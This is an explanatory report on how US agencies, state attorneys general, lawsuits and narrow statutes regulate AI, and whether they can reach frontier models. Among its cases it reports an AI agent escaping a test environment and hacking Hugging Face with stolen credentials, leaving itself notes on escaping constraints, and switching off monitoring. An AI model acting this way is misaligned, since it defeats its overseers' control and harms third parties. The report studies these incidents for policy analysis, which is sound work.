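# How consumer-protection agencies and single-harm laws came to regulate AI in the United States, and whether they can reach frontier models

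## How the United States oversees AI without an AI regulator

The United States has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI) and no federal agency whose job is to regulate it. It relies instead on powers that agencies held before chatbots existed, a growing set of single-harm statutes, and lawsuits under general consumer and injury law. A single-harm statute targets one kind of AI harm, and legislators usually pass it after a publicised case. The best-known ones deal with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people), synthetic CSAM (child sexual abuse material made or altered with AI), and companion chatbots, which people use for a continuing personal relationship and which some families blame for deaths.

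No federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. President Donald Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in his June 2026 order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order encourages developers to give the government early access to new models but expressly disclaims any licensing scheme, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out. In September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House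 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

### Who can act, and what they can order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the closest thing the United States has to a general consumer watchdog. Its main tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce and applies to chatbots much as it applies to other products. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (FTC, 2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A practice can be unfair without any false statement, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

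A complaint or a news story can prompt an FTC investigation. The staff can then send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that compels documents, testimony and written answers before any lawsuit. The Commission can also make companies answer questions for a general study that isn't tied to a case. To bring charges, it needs "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law. The company can fight the charges before an administrative judge or sign a consent order, a settlement that binds it to stated conduct for years without a trial or an admission of liability.

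A first violation of Section 5 generally carries no fine, but each breach of a final order does, and a federal court sets the amount. The Commission can ask a court for an injunction (an order to do something or to stop doing it), even against a company that is only "about to violate" the law. It can also write general rules, but only for practices it has reason to think are widespread, and only after offering hearings that allow some cross-examination.

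Other federal agencies regulate AI in their own fields, such as lending, medicine or exports. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reviews eleven groups of federal powers, including the Defense Production Act and the rules on dangerous pathogens. It rates the FTC's consumer-protection powers among the more promising.

State legislatures have more freedom than any agency because they can create new legal duties. They can also act before anyone is injured, although a publicised injury often prompts them. California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted. The main limit on state legislatures is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress could preempt state AI laws by statute, but by December 2026 it had passed no general statute doing so. A president cannot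 preempt state laws by order alone, so the Trump administration has gone to court. An earlier executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, as the law firm Taft recalled in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), and the department has joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

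State attorneys general have taken frontier developers to court. Each enforces a state consumer-protection act, the state's counterpart to Section 5, which private plaintiffs can sometimes use too. Many can also sue under common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. The Florida Attorney General's Office relied on both when it sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June 2026. Its complaint has ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction and disgorgement, which is the surrender of profits (PPC Land, 2026).

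Product liability makes a seller pay for injuries caused by a defective product, whether the defect is in the design or a missing warning. In some forms, the injured person need not prove carelessness. Whether a chatbot is a "product" at all is still disputed, which is why The Next Web called this claim the most consequential part of Florida's case. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, and a court can order it stopped. The doctrine developed from cases about blocked roads and polluted rivers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, now applies it to the way OpenAI develops its models, arguing that the company's conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

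An attorney general can sue without an injured client if they judge that the case serves the public, but in practice an incident tends to come first. According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office began investigating after an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The suit also alleges that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive. That theory could matter for voluntary commitments too, because a company that breaks a safety promise may have misled its customers, even though nobody could have sued it for declining to make the promise.

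Private plaintiffs need an injury of their own. They can ask for money and, in many cases, an injunction. One woman, suing as Doe, alleges that ChatGPT worsened the delusions of a man who stalked her and that OpenAI failed to restrict his account after she reported him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists her claims as negligence, design defect, failure to warn and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. A possible obstacle to suits like hers is Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people supply, such as users' posts on a forum. Plaintiffs argue that the law does not protect a chatbot's replies, because the chatbot composes them itself.

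Courts can act only after someone sues. They can then stop conduct, award damages, set penalties or strike down a statute. A judge who sides with California could change how OpenAI tests its models. The order would serve as a warning to Google and Anthropic but would not bind them.

### Frontier models and the size of the harm

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, whether or not its developer has released it. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from such a model through help with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks, or loss of human control over the system.

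The influential early paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), included risk in its definition of frontier models, describing them as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that the definition was too loose for a regulator to use. Separating the model from the risk is also useful because a frontier model can do ordinary harm. If a chatbot running on the world's most advanced model gives one person dangerous medical advice, the case does not involve frontier risk.

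Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and copies can spread quickly. In 2023 they thought deployed models did not yet appear to have severely dangerous capabilities, but that judgment is now dated. The OpenAI agent that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped an isolated test environment, and it got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. This fell well short of a catastrophe, but hacking skill and escape from control were both on the paper's list of dangers.

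The law treats harms differently depending on who is hurt and how many people are affected. Harm to a user is a typical consumer-protection case, because the injured person dealt with the company and may have relied on its claims. Harm to a third party, such as Doe or Hugging Face, affects someone who never used the app. Section 5 fits these cases less well because both of its tests concern consumers, so negligence and nuisance law matter more. Catastrophic harm affects very many people at once, and a damages award may then be worth little because the losses could exceed everything the company owns.

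### Use, product, model, company

Rules on AI also differ in what they govern. A rule on a use restricts something people do with AI, such as publishing sexual deepfakes, whatever software they choose. A rule on a product governs something a company offers to the public, such as a companion chatbot that must remind users it is not human. A rule on a model applies to the trained system underneath, which may power thousands of products. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require approval before an advanced model's release, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explained. A rule on a company governs the developer as an organisation, including who checks the safety work, what the board is told about it and which incidents the company must report. Consent orders usually work this way, as does the White House accord, though the accord has no legal force.

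Many laws combine rules on products with rules on models or companies. The difference is clearest before a developer releases a model, a stage at which harm is already possible, since the agent that broke into Hugging Face came out of a test. The company has not yet sold the model and no consumer has relied on it, so a product rule has little to apply to, but a rule on the model or the company can still apply.

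### Timeline

- **February 2019:** Trump signs an executive order to promote American leadership in AI.
- **October 2019:** California enacts two deepfake laws, one on sexual images and one on elections.
- **October 30, 2023:** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).
- **September 2024:** The FTC announces Operation AI Comply, a group of cases over deceptive AI claims and schemes.
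- **October 2024:** A Florida mother sues the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death.
- **January 13, 2025:** Bonta warns businesses that existing California law already covers AI, as Clough (2025) reported in *California's AG Warns Businesses State Is Not AI 'Wild West'*.
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump, back in office, revokes Biden's order.
- **May 2025:** Trump signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law on intimate images that people publish without consent, deepfakes included.
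- **September and October 2025:** California enacts a frontier-model law and then a companion-chatbot law.
- **November 25, 2025:** A coalition of 36 attorneys general opposes federal preemption in a letter to Congress, the subject of the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws, and New York enacts its own frontier-model law.
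- **June 1, 2026:** Florida sues OpenAI, which its attorney general calls a first for any state, in a report carried by Fortune (2026).
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security.
- **July 21, 2026:** OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in.
- **July 23, 2026:** House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, with national standards for the largest developers.
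- **August 3, 2026:** The administration asks developers to look over a new safety framework, the subject of SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).
- **September 17, 2026:** Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, finds that none of the eleven has reached the House floor.
- **September 29, 2026:** Six AI companies sign the White House accord.
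- **November 16, 2026:** California sues OpenAI, which at least eight other states are already suing over its chatbot.
- **December 4, 2026:** Three frontier-model bills are before Congress, and none would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### The question

People disagree about whether this patchwork is a good way to govern AI and whether it can reach frontier models before they do very large harm. Some think existing law, properly enforced, is enough, or at least the right place to start. In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, Klarman and Conner (2024) identified more than 80 steps the federal executive could take, though they acknowledged that these would not be enough by themselves. Others want one federal rule to replace the state laws, so that developers face the uniform national standards that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promised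 in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Still others, including Anderljung and colleagues, think frontier models need their own law, because companies are unlikely to regulate themselves well enough and the government needs both information about their work and the power to enforce safety standards.

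## How a scandal becomes a statute or an enforcement campaign

Nobody designed the patchwork, and most of its pieces date from the weeks or months after a particular person suffered a harm that made the news, when officials wanted to respond and looked for something they could use. Political scientists had described most of the steps in this process long before chatbots became a concern.

### The usual sequence

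The process starts with a victim the public sympathizes with. In October 2023, a classmate used AI to make fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and shared them. Berry later campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Officials then look for an existing law that fits, because using one is much quicker than passing a new one. After a robocall imitated President Biden's voice two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, ruled that a 1991 law on "artificial" voices also covered AI-generated voices.

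When no law quite fits a scandal, officials sometimes stretch an existing one. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, suggesting that the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, although the agent had come out of an internal test and its main victim was another company. They told OpenAI to preserve its documents and to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely. They couldn't enforce these demands by letter, but three weeks later Alabama, one of the fifteen states, issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

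Where existing laws don't apply, legislators write a narrow bill to fill the gap. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced in September 2026, would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidelines for deploying AI agents securely, including by keeping tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, pointed out that most organisations could ignore the guidelines, though the bill would push federal contractors to follow them. Some of the earliest AI laws came about in a similar way. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits high-profile incidents with prompting an Illinois law on AI in video job interviews and a California law that makes bots identify themselves.

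Other states then copy the first one to act. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks, according to the ABA Journal. Five and a half months later, at least eight states were suing the company over its chatbot. Joint letters make copying easier, since one office can do the drafting and the rest only have to sign. Private lawyers copy cases too. In November 2025, two organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of teenagers and adults, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

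A case can stop at any of these steps, including before any law is passed. After a family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over a teenager's suicide, California Attorney General Bonta talked to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that within a month Bonta was "encouraged" by what OpenAI had done. Bonta did not go to court until after a different incident the following summer.

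### Focusing events and policy windows

John Kingdon set out the standard theory of why policy change comes in bursts in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He had interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and wanted to explain why some ideas got serious attention while others that were just as good did not. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the theory as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

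Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams. The first is problems that people want the government to fix. The second is proposals, which specialists may work on for years before anyone else cares. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood, and who holds which office. Occasionally the streams meet, and a stalled proposal has a real chance for a short time. Kingdon called this a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs are people who want a window to open and keep a proposal ready for it.

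On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agent had hacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It was written before the public knew about the break-in, since the posted draft is dated July 13, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

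The substance of the FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, was even older. Its sponsors had drawn it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A month later, the incident led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to propose adding language on how developers contain their models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

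Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely for any jolt that can open a policy window, including disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and even a politician's personal experiences. The political scientist Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, keeps only the disasters. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, is harmful or hints at greater harm to come, strikes a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and the people in charge at the same time. The timing matters because it leaves interest groups no time to prepare. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event mattered until later, and he suggests looking at the two years that follow.

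*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed which issues dominated a policy field. But passing a law takes much more than attention, and the law may have little to do with the event. Birkland once thought that focusing events taught policymakers what had gone wrong, but has since backed away from this view. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, much of which the political right had wanted for years, well before the commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004.

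Institutions also respond to a scandal with the powers they have. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and much else. Congress had little power over most of these, so its laws concentrated on harsher penalties and money for school security. Similarly, when an AI agent hacks a company, an attorney general may have little power over the causes and so rely on a consumer-protection act.

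### Drugs, oil and video tapes

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing whether it was safe. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The law did not require safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because Massengill had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. State attorneys general use the same approach today when they treat a safety failure as a deceptive claim.

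Congress had been arguing since 1933 about a replacement for the weak drug law of 1906. About eight months after the first reports of deaths, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Thalidomide led to the next big change. The sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. It never went on sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. But the manufacturer had given out samples, and there were some American victims. The Washington Post told Kelsey's story on July 15, 1962, and President John F. Kennedy signed amendments to the drug law 87 days later.

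Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about prices. The amendments borrowed from his bill and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. That requirement had little to do with the thalidomide scandal, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. The amendments also ended a rule that was relevant to the scandal, which let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

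The third case was much smaller. In September 1987, while the Senate was considering Robert Bork for the Supreme Court, a Washington newspaper printed a list of films his household had rented. The list was innocuous, but it alarmed members of Congress, who rented films themselves. Within 13 months they had passed the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which stops video shops from disclosing what their customers rent. An early version also covered library records, but senators dropped that part because they couldn't agree on when the police should have access.

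Two of these scandals gave a regulator general power over a whole industry, and one produced a rule about video shops. The number of victims partly explains the difference. But Bork's case could have led to a broader law, since any business might have leaked a customer's records, and the failed library provision shows that senators had noticed this. The drug cases also involved an existing agency that knew what powers it lacked and had allies in Congress with a bill under way, while privacy had no such agency.

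Oil spills offer some support for this reading. *After Disaster*, Birkland's study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, finds that different kinds of disaster lead to different politics. The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil-spill cleanup legislation, so Congress again had old proposals to draw on. Four or five cases can't prove much, but none of these scandals created a regulator from nothing, which is what a general AI agency would require. Many AI bills have been drafted by now, but AI, unlike drugs in 1937, has no agency with the job of getting one passed.

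### How long the responses took

The table gives the main AI cases. Where the exact day is uncertain, the gap is approximate.

| Trigger | Instrument | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Fake nude images of Elliston Berry, October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | About 19 months |
| Fake Biden robocall, January 21, 2024 | FCC ruling under a 1991 law, February 8, 2024 | 18 days |
| Death of a Florida 14-year-old who used Character.AI, February 28, 2024 | The mother's lawsuit, October 22, 2024 | About 8 months |
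| That lawsuit, the first of the chatbot-death suits to draw wide attention | California's companion-chatbot law, October 2025 | About 12 months |
| Press report on Meta's internal chatbot rules, August 14, 2025 | Letter from 44 attorneys general, August 25, 2025 | 11 days |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot, undresses people in photos at users' request, late December 2025 | California investigation of xAI, January 14, 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks |
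| OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, July 21, 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act introduced, July 23 | 2 days |
| The same | Letter from 15 attorneys general, August 3 | 13 days |
| The same | Alabama's subpoena, August 24 | 34 days |
| The same | Stop Rogue AI Act introduced, September 3 | 44 days |
| The same | California's lawsuit, November 16 | 118 days |
| The same | Federal statute | None after 136 days (December 4) |

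Letters, investigations and rulings under old laws took between 11 days and about five weeks. California took nearly four months to sue over the Hugging Face incident, and the two statutes took a year or more. Introducing a bill is the fastest response, but it changes nothing by itself. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year after enactment to write its standards. Sabin noted in September that AI bills had made little progress in Congress that session.

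The gaps depend on the starting date. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Counting from the first day of the attack adds 12 days to every gap. A bigger problem is that the table includes only scandals that led to something, so it can't show how often a scandal leads to nothing.

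Acting quickly can also mean legislating before the facts are known. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill four days before Hugging Face published its technical account of the break-in. If the bill had become law that week, Congress would have acted before finding out what had happened, as it did after September 11.

### Harms that do not make the news

This process works best for harm that is visible, recent, and easy to blame on someone. Kingdon's example was the plane crash. Flying is safer than driving, but a crash kills many people in one place on one day, so it gets far more attention than the same number of deaths scattered across the roads. Similarly, a chatbot that talks one teenager into suicide gets more attention than one that makes a million people slightly worse at judging evidence, even if the second does more harm in total.

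State legislators' own reports on AI show the same tendency. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state policy committees, found that the committees wrote them after companies had widely deployed the technology, and that the reports treated harms as individual rather than systemic. To address algorithmic bias, for instance, committees tended to ask for a risk assessment of each model without addressing the wider causes.

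Frontier risks are even less likely to lead to a statute or an enforcement campaign, because the harm has not happened. No victim can testify about an engineered pandemic that a future model might help someone start. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They pointed out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s had used such demands to delay regulation. They proposed starting with rules that help people identify and study the risks, so that governments need not wait for a disaster to learn about them.

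Companies may also hold evidence that outsiders cannot see. According to press reports cited by the Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories, an OpenAI agent had earlier left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Earlier tests had also found cases in which somebody or something had disconnected the monitoring systems. These facts were important for a regulator worried about loss of control, but they played no part in public debate until after the break-in, when reporters had a reason to investigate and insiders had a reason to talk.

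A leak can also prompt officials to act. The letter from 44 attorneys general in August 2025 followed the publication of internal documents in which Meta allowed its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). But regulators who depend on leaks will learn about some companies and not others.

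### Near misses

Arguably, it takes only a near miss, not a catastrophe. Under Birkland's definition, an event counts even if it only suggests greater harm to come. Thalidomide is the best historical example. The United States mostly escaped, but Congress tightened the law within three months of learning how close the country had come to disaster.

The Hugging Face break-in is another example. Nobody has shown that it injured anyone or that any consumer lost money, yet within four months it had led to several bills, a joint letter, a subpoena and a major lawsuit. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) got round the lack of an injured person by presenting the public as the victim, forced to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This is evidence against the view that American law has to wait until someone is hurt.

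The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, killed no one, by most accounts, and did no visible damage. The industry told Congress that the accident was a success because the backup systems had worked. Both sides of the nuclear debate had settled on their positions years before, and Birkland found that the accident led to less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill, which produced pictures of oil-covered birds. Companies know that a near miss can be presented as a reassurance as well as a warning.

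They can also try to shift attention from the event to the general problem. After 1989, oil companies' representatives preferred to talk to Congress about oil spills in general and avoided linking the subject to the Exxon Valdez. OpenAI has made a similar argument. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that California's suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, as Boone reported. He may well be right about the other labs, which would be a reason to regulate all of them.

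A near miss also has to become public. The Hugging Face incident was unusual in this respect because the agent broke into another company, whose staff detected it, told the FBI and published what they found. OpenAI had not noticed, and if the agent had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, the public might have learned about it much later or not at all. Companies do sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and Bonta put that admission in California's complaint the next month. Other developers will have noticed, and unless a law requires them to report incidents, some may decide to say less.

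## The view that existing law, properly enforced, is enough

Many officials and legal scholars think the United States already has most of the AI law it needs and should concentrate on enforcing it. Some would punish harmful uses of AI and otherwise leave the technology alone, while others want agencies to apply their existing powers much more broadly. A few scholars would rely mainly on injury lawsuits, so that developers pay for the damage they cause.

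### "No AI exemption"

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, gave this view its slogan. In April 2023, when four federal agencies promised to apply their existing powers to automated systems, the FTC quoted her as saying, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." In March 2024, an audience member asked Khan when the law should treat an act differently because it was committed with AI. She replied that price fixing and fraud were already illegal, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

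Her Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson, takes a similar view. He has said that imposing comprehensive rules at the start of a possible technological revolution "would be foolish", as Kim noted in *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*. He explained why in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), objecting to the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake product reviews. He wrote that people who lie or steal with generative AI deserve the same punishment as if they had used "quill and parchment". But he argued that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI as such, and that fraudsters can misuse pencils and word processors too. Ferguson would hold the maker of a tool with lawful uses responsible only if the maker knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool to break the law.

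Under that condition, most misuse of a frontier model would be the user's crime alone, because a developer with millions of users seldom knows what any one of them is planning. Someone planning a mass-casualty attack may not care about the penalty. Ferguson's test could still cover a case like Doe's, since she says she warned OpenAI about a particular man.

Khan went further. She wanted clear limits on training data and said that some sensitive data, such as health records and people's locations, should be off limits, according to The Record's *FTC’s Khan warns tech industry*. The two chairs agreed that AI had no exemption from existing law, but they disagreed on how far that law governs the way companies build it.

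In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that the law should regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it. Perault wrote the paper for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has an interest in the question. Perault points out that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how to make hammers. Congress likewise left the internet's basic protocols alone and held people responsible for what they did online. Perault argues that rules on development would burden small companies, which can't afford many lawyers, without directly protecting anyone from fraud, and would rather spend the money on technical training for prosecutors.

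The hammer example favors this view, but the law does regulate how companies make drugs and aircraft, partly because a mistake can kill many people before any case reaches court. Much of the dispute is over whether frontier models are more like hammers or more like aircraft.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a scholarly case against new rules, arguing that new technologies tend to produce wonder, then fear, then bad laws. One example is the printing press, which the English Crown at first found useful for publishing royal proclamations. The Crown later made printers get licences and submit their texts to censors.

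Dickinson also relies on the distinction between rules and standards. A posted speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules are easier to follow, but somebody has to work out the details in advance, and changing them is slow. Standards leave the details to a judge who knows what happened. Dickinson thinks broad standards such as negligence and deception will usually adapt better when technology changes quickly. In Dickinson's view, new technology should be lawful by default, and the law should respond when the technology injures someone.

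The printing example supports this argument less than it appears to. The Crown wanted to suppress dissent, and it turned to licensing partly because many copies of a pamphlet might already be in circulation by the time it caught the printer. Enforcement could also come too late to stop copies of a dangerous model from spreading.

### Old powers, used harder

*How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, by Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for using existing federal powers on AI. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and Governing for Impact, which works on regulatory policy, published it in June 2024. The White House budget office had told agencies in 2020 to list the powers they could use, but according to the plan, only the health department seems to have answered in detail. The plan reviews the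 powers of the White House and of the labor, education, housing and financial regulators, and makes the 80-odd recommendations that Klarman and Conner later promoted.

Many of these concern employers and lenders. For example, the budget office could make federal contractors, who employ about a fifth of American workers, test automated employment systems before using them. Klarman and Conner also described two steps that come closer to reaching frontier models. The government could plan for AI emergencies, including when to freeze assets or block transactions connected with a system contributing to a crisis. It could also designate the biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as systemically important under the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve would then supervise the companies whose computers run many AI models. But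 it would supervise them for risks to the financial system, and a model that is very good at designing pathogens might pose no such risk.

Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues did not assess how likely each recommendation was to survive a lawsuit, and said someone would have to do so before acting. They expected the Supreme Court to weaken or end the doctrine that judges should defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and the Court ended it later that month. The plan also depended on a president who wanted to carry it out, and seven months later Trump was back in office. Existing powers are available immediately, but nobody can make an unwilling administration use most of them. The plan's supporters called new legislation "vital", and turned to existing powers mainly because they didn't expect Congress to act.

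State attorneys general don't need the president's agreement. In January 2025 California's Rob Bonta issued two legal advisories, one for consumers and businesses and one for health care. According to his office's later summary, they told companies that "develop, sell, or use" AI that they had to obey existing California law, so the warning covered companies that build AI as well as those that use it. An advisory creates no new duties, but it tells companies how the attorney general interprets existing ones. Later that year Bonta warned 12 large AI companies about their legal responsibility to children as consumers.

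Other attorneys general have taken the same position, including in a joint statement described in CLEAR's *US attorneys general* (July 2026). But many of them think enforcement is not enough on its own. Bonta, who opposes federal preemption, also backed a 2025 bill to keep some companion chatbots away from children.

Even Ferguson's FTC has begun to stretch its powers. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which companies that secretly distort their models' answers for ideological reasons could be deceiving consumers (FTC, 2026). The theory is that a company implies a chatbot's answers are objective by selling it. Moriarty (2026), a former adviser to Khan, argued in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the same reasoning would cover other things users might reasonably expect, such as the security of their data. Moriarty also pointed out that the Commission had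 once rejected a similar theory, that merely selling a product implies a basic level of safety. Consumer-protection law may treat all technologies alike, but how broadly it applies depends a good deal on who enforces it.

### Liability as the main regulator

If someone's pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, the owner has to pay, however carefully they kept it. This is strict liability, which applies to uncommon activities that are dangerous even when people take care. Weil compares frontier AI development to these activities in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Developers and their customers get most of the benefit of a more capable model, while outsiders bear most of the risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability deals with this problem directly. (Tort law is the law of civil injuries, including negligence and product liability.) Weil was replying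 to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived.

However, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil argues that current tort law is inadequate, mainly because victims have to prove negligence and courts can award punitive damages (money meant to punish and deter) only in limited circumstances. Weil would apply strict liability and make punitive damages easier to get. A 2026 talk, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, added compulsory insurance, with requirements that rise as models gain dangerous capabilities. Judges could make some of these changes themselves, but requiring insurance would almost certainly take a statute.

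Dickinson is more confident in the law as it stands. Proving negligence is hard when nobody can explain why a neural network did what it did, but courts have faced similar problems. Under the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer negligence from the kind of accident that normally happens only when someone was careless. In 2013 a federal judge let claims over suddenly accelerating Toyotas go ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug.

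The investors who say existing law is enough want to change liability law in the other direction. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a16z asks for a presumption that users, not developers, are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce. It also wants legislators to consider caps on damages and a deadline for suing after a product's release. These would also be new rules, and they would weaken the deterrent Weil relies on.

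### The shared argument

Despite these differences, most people who favour enforcement first accept something like this argument:

1. AI can do many kinds of harm, and nobody can predict most of them.
2. Courts and agencies learn case by case, from things that actually happened.
3. Legislators who act early have to guess, and their mistakes tend to last.
4. General law already covers most of the harmful conduct, and officials can enforce it in time.

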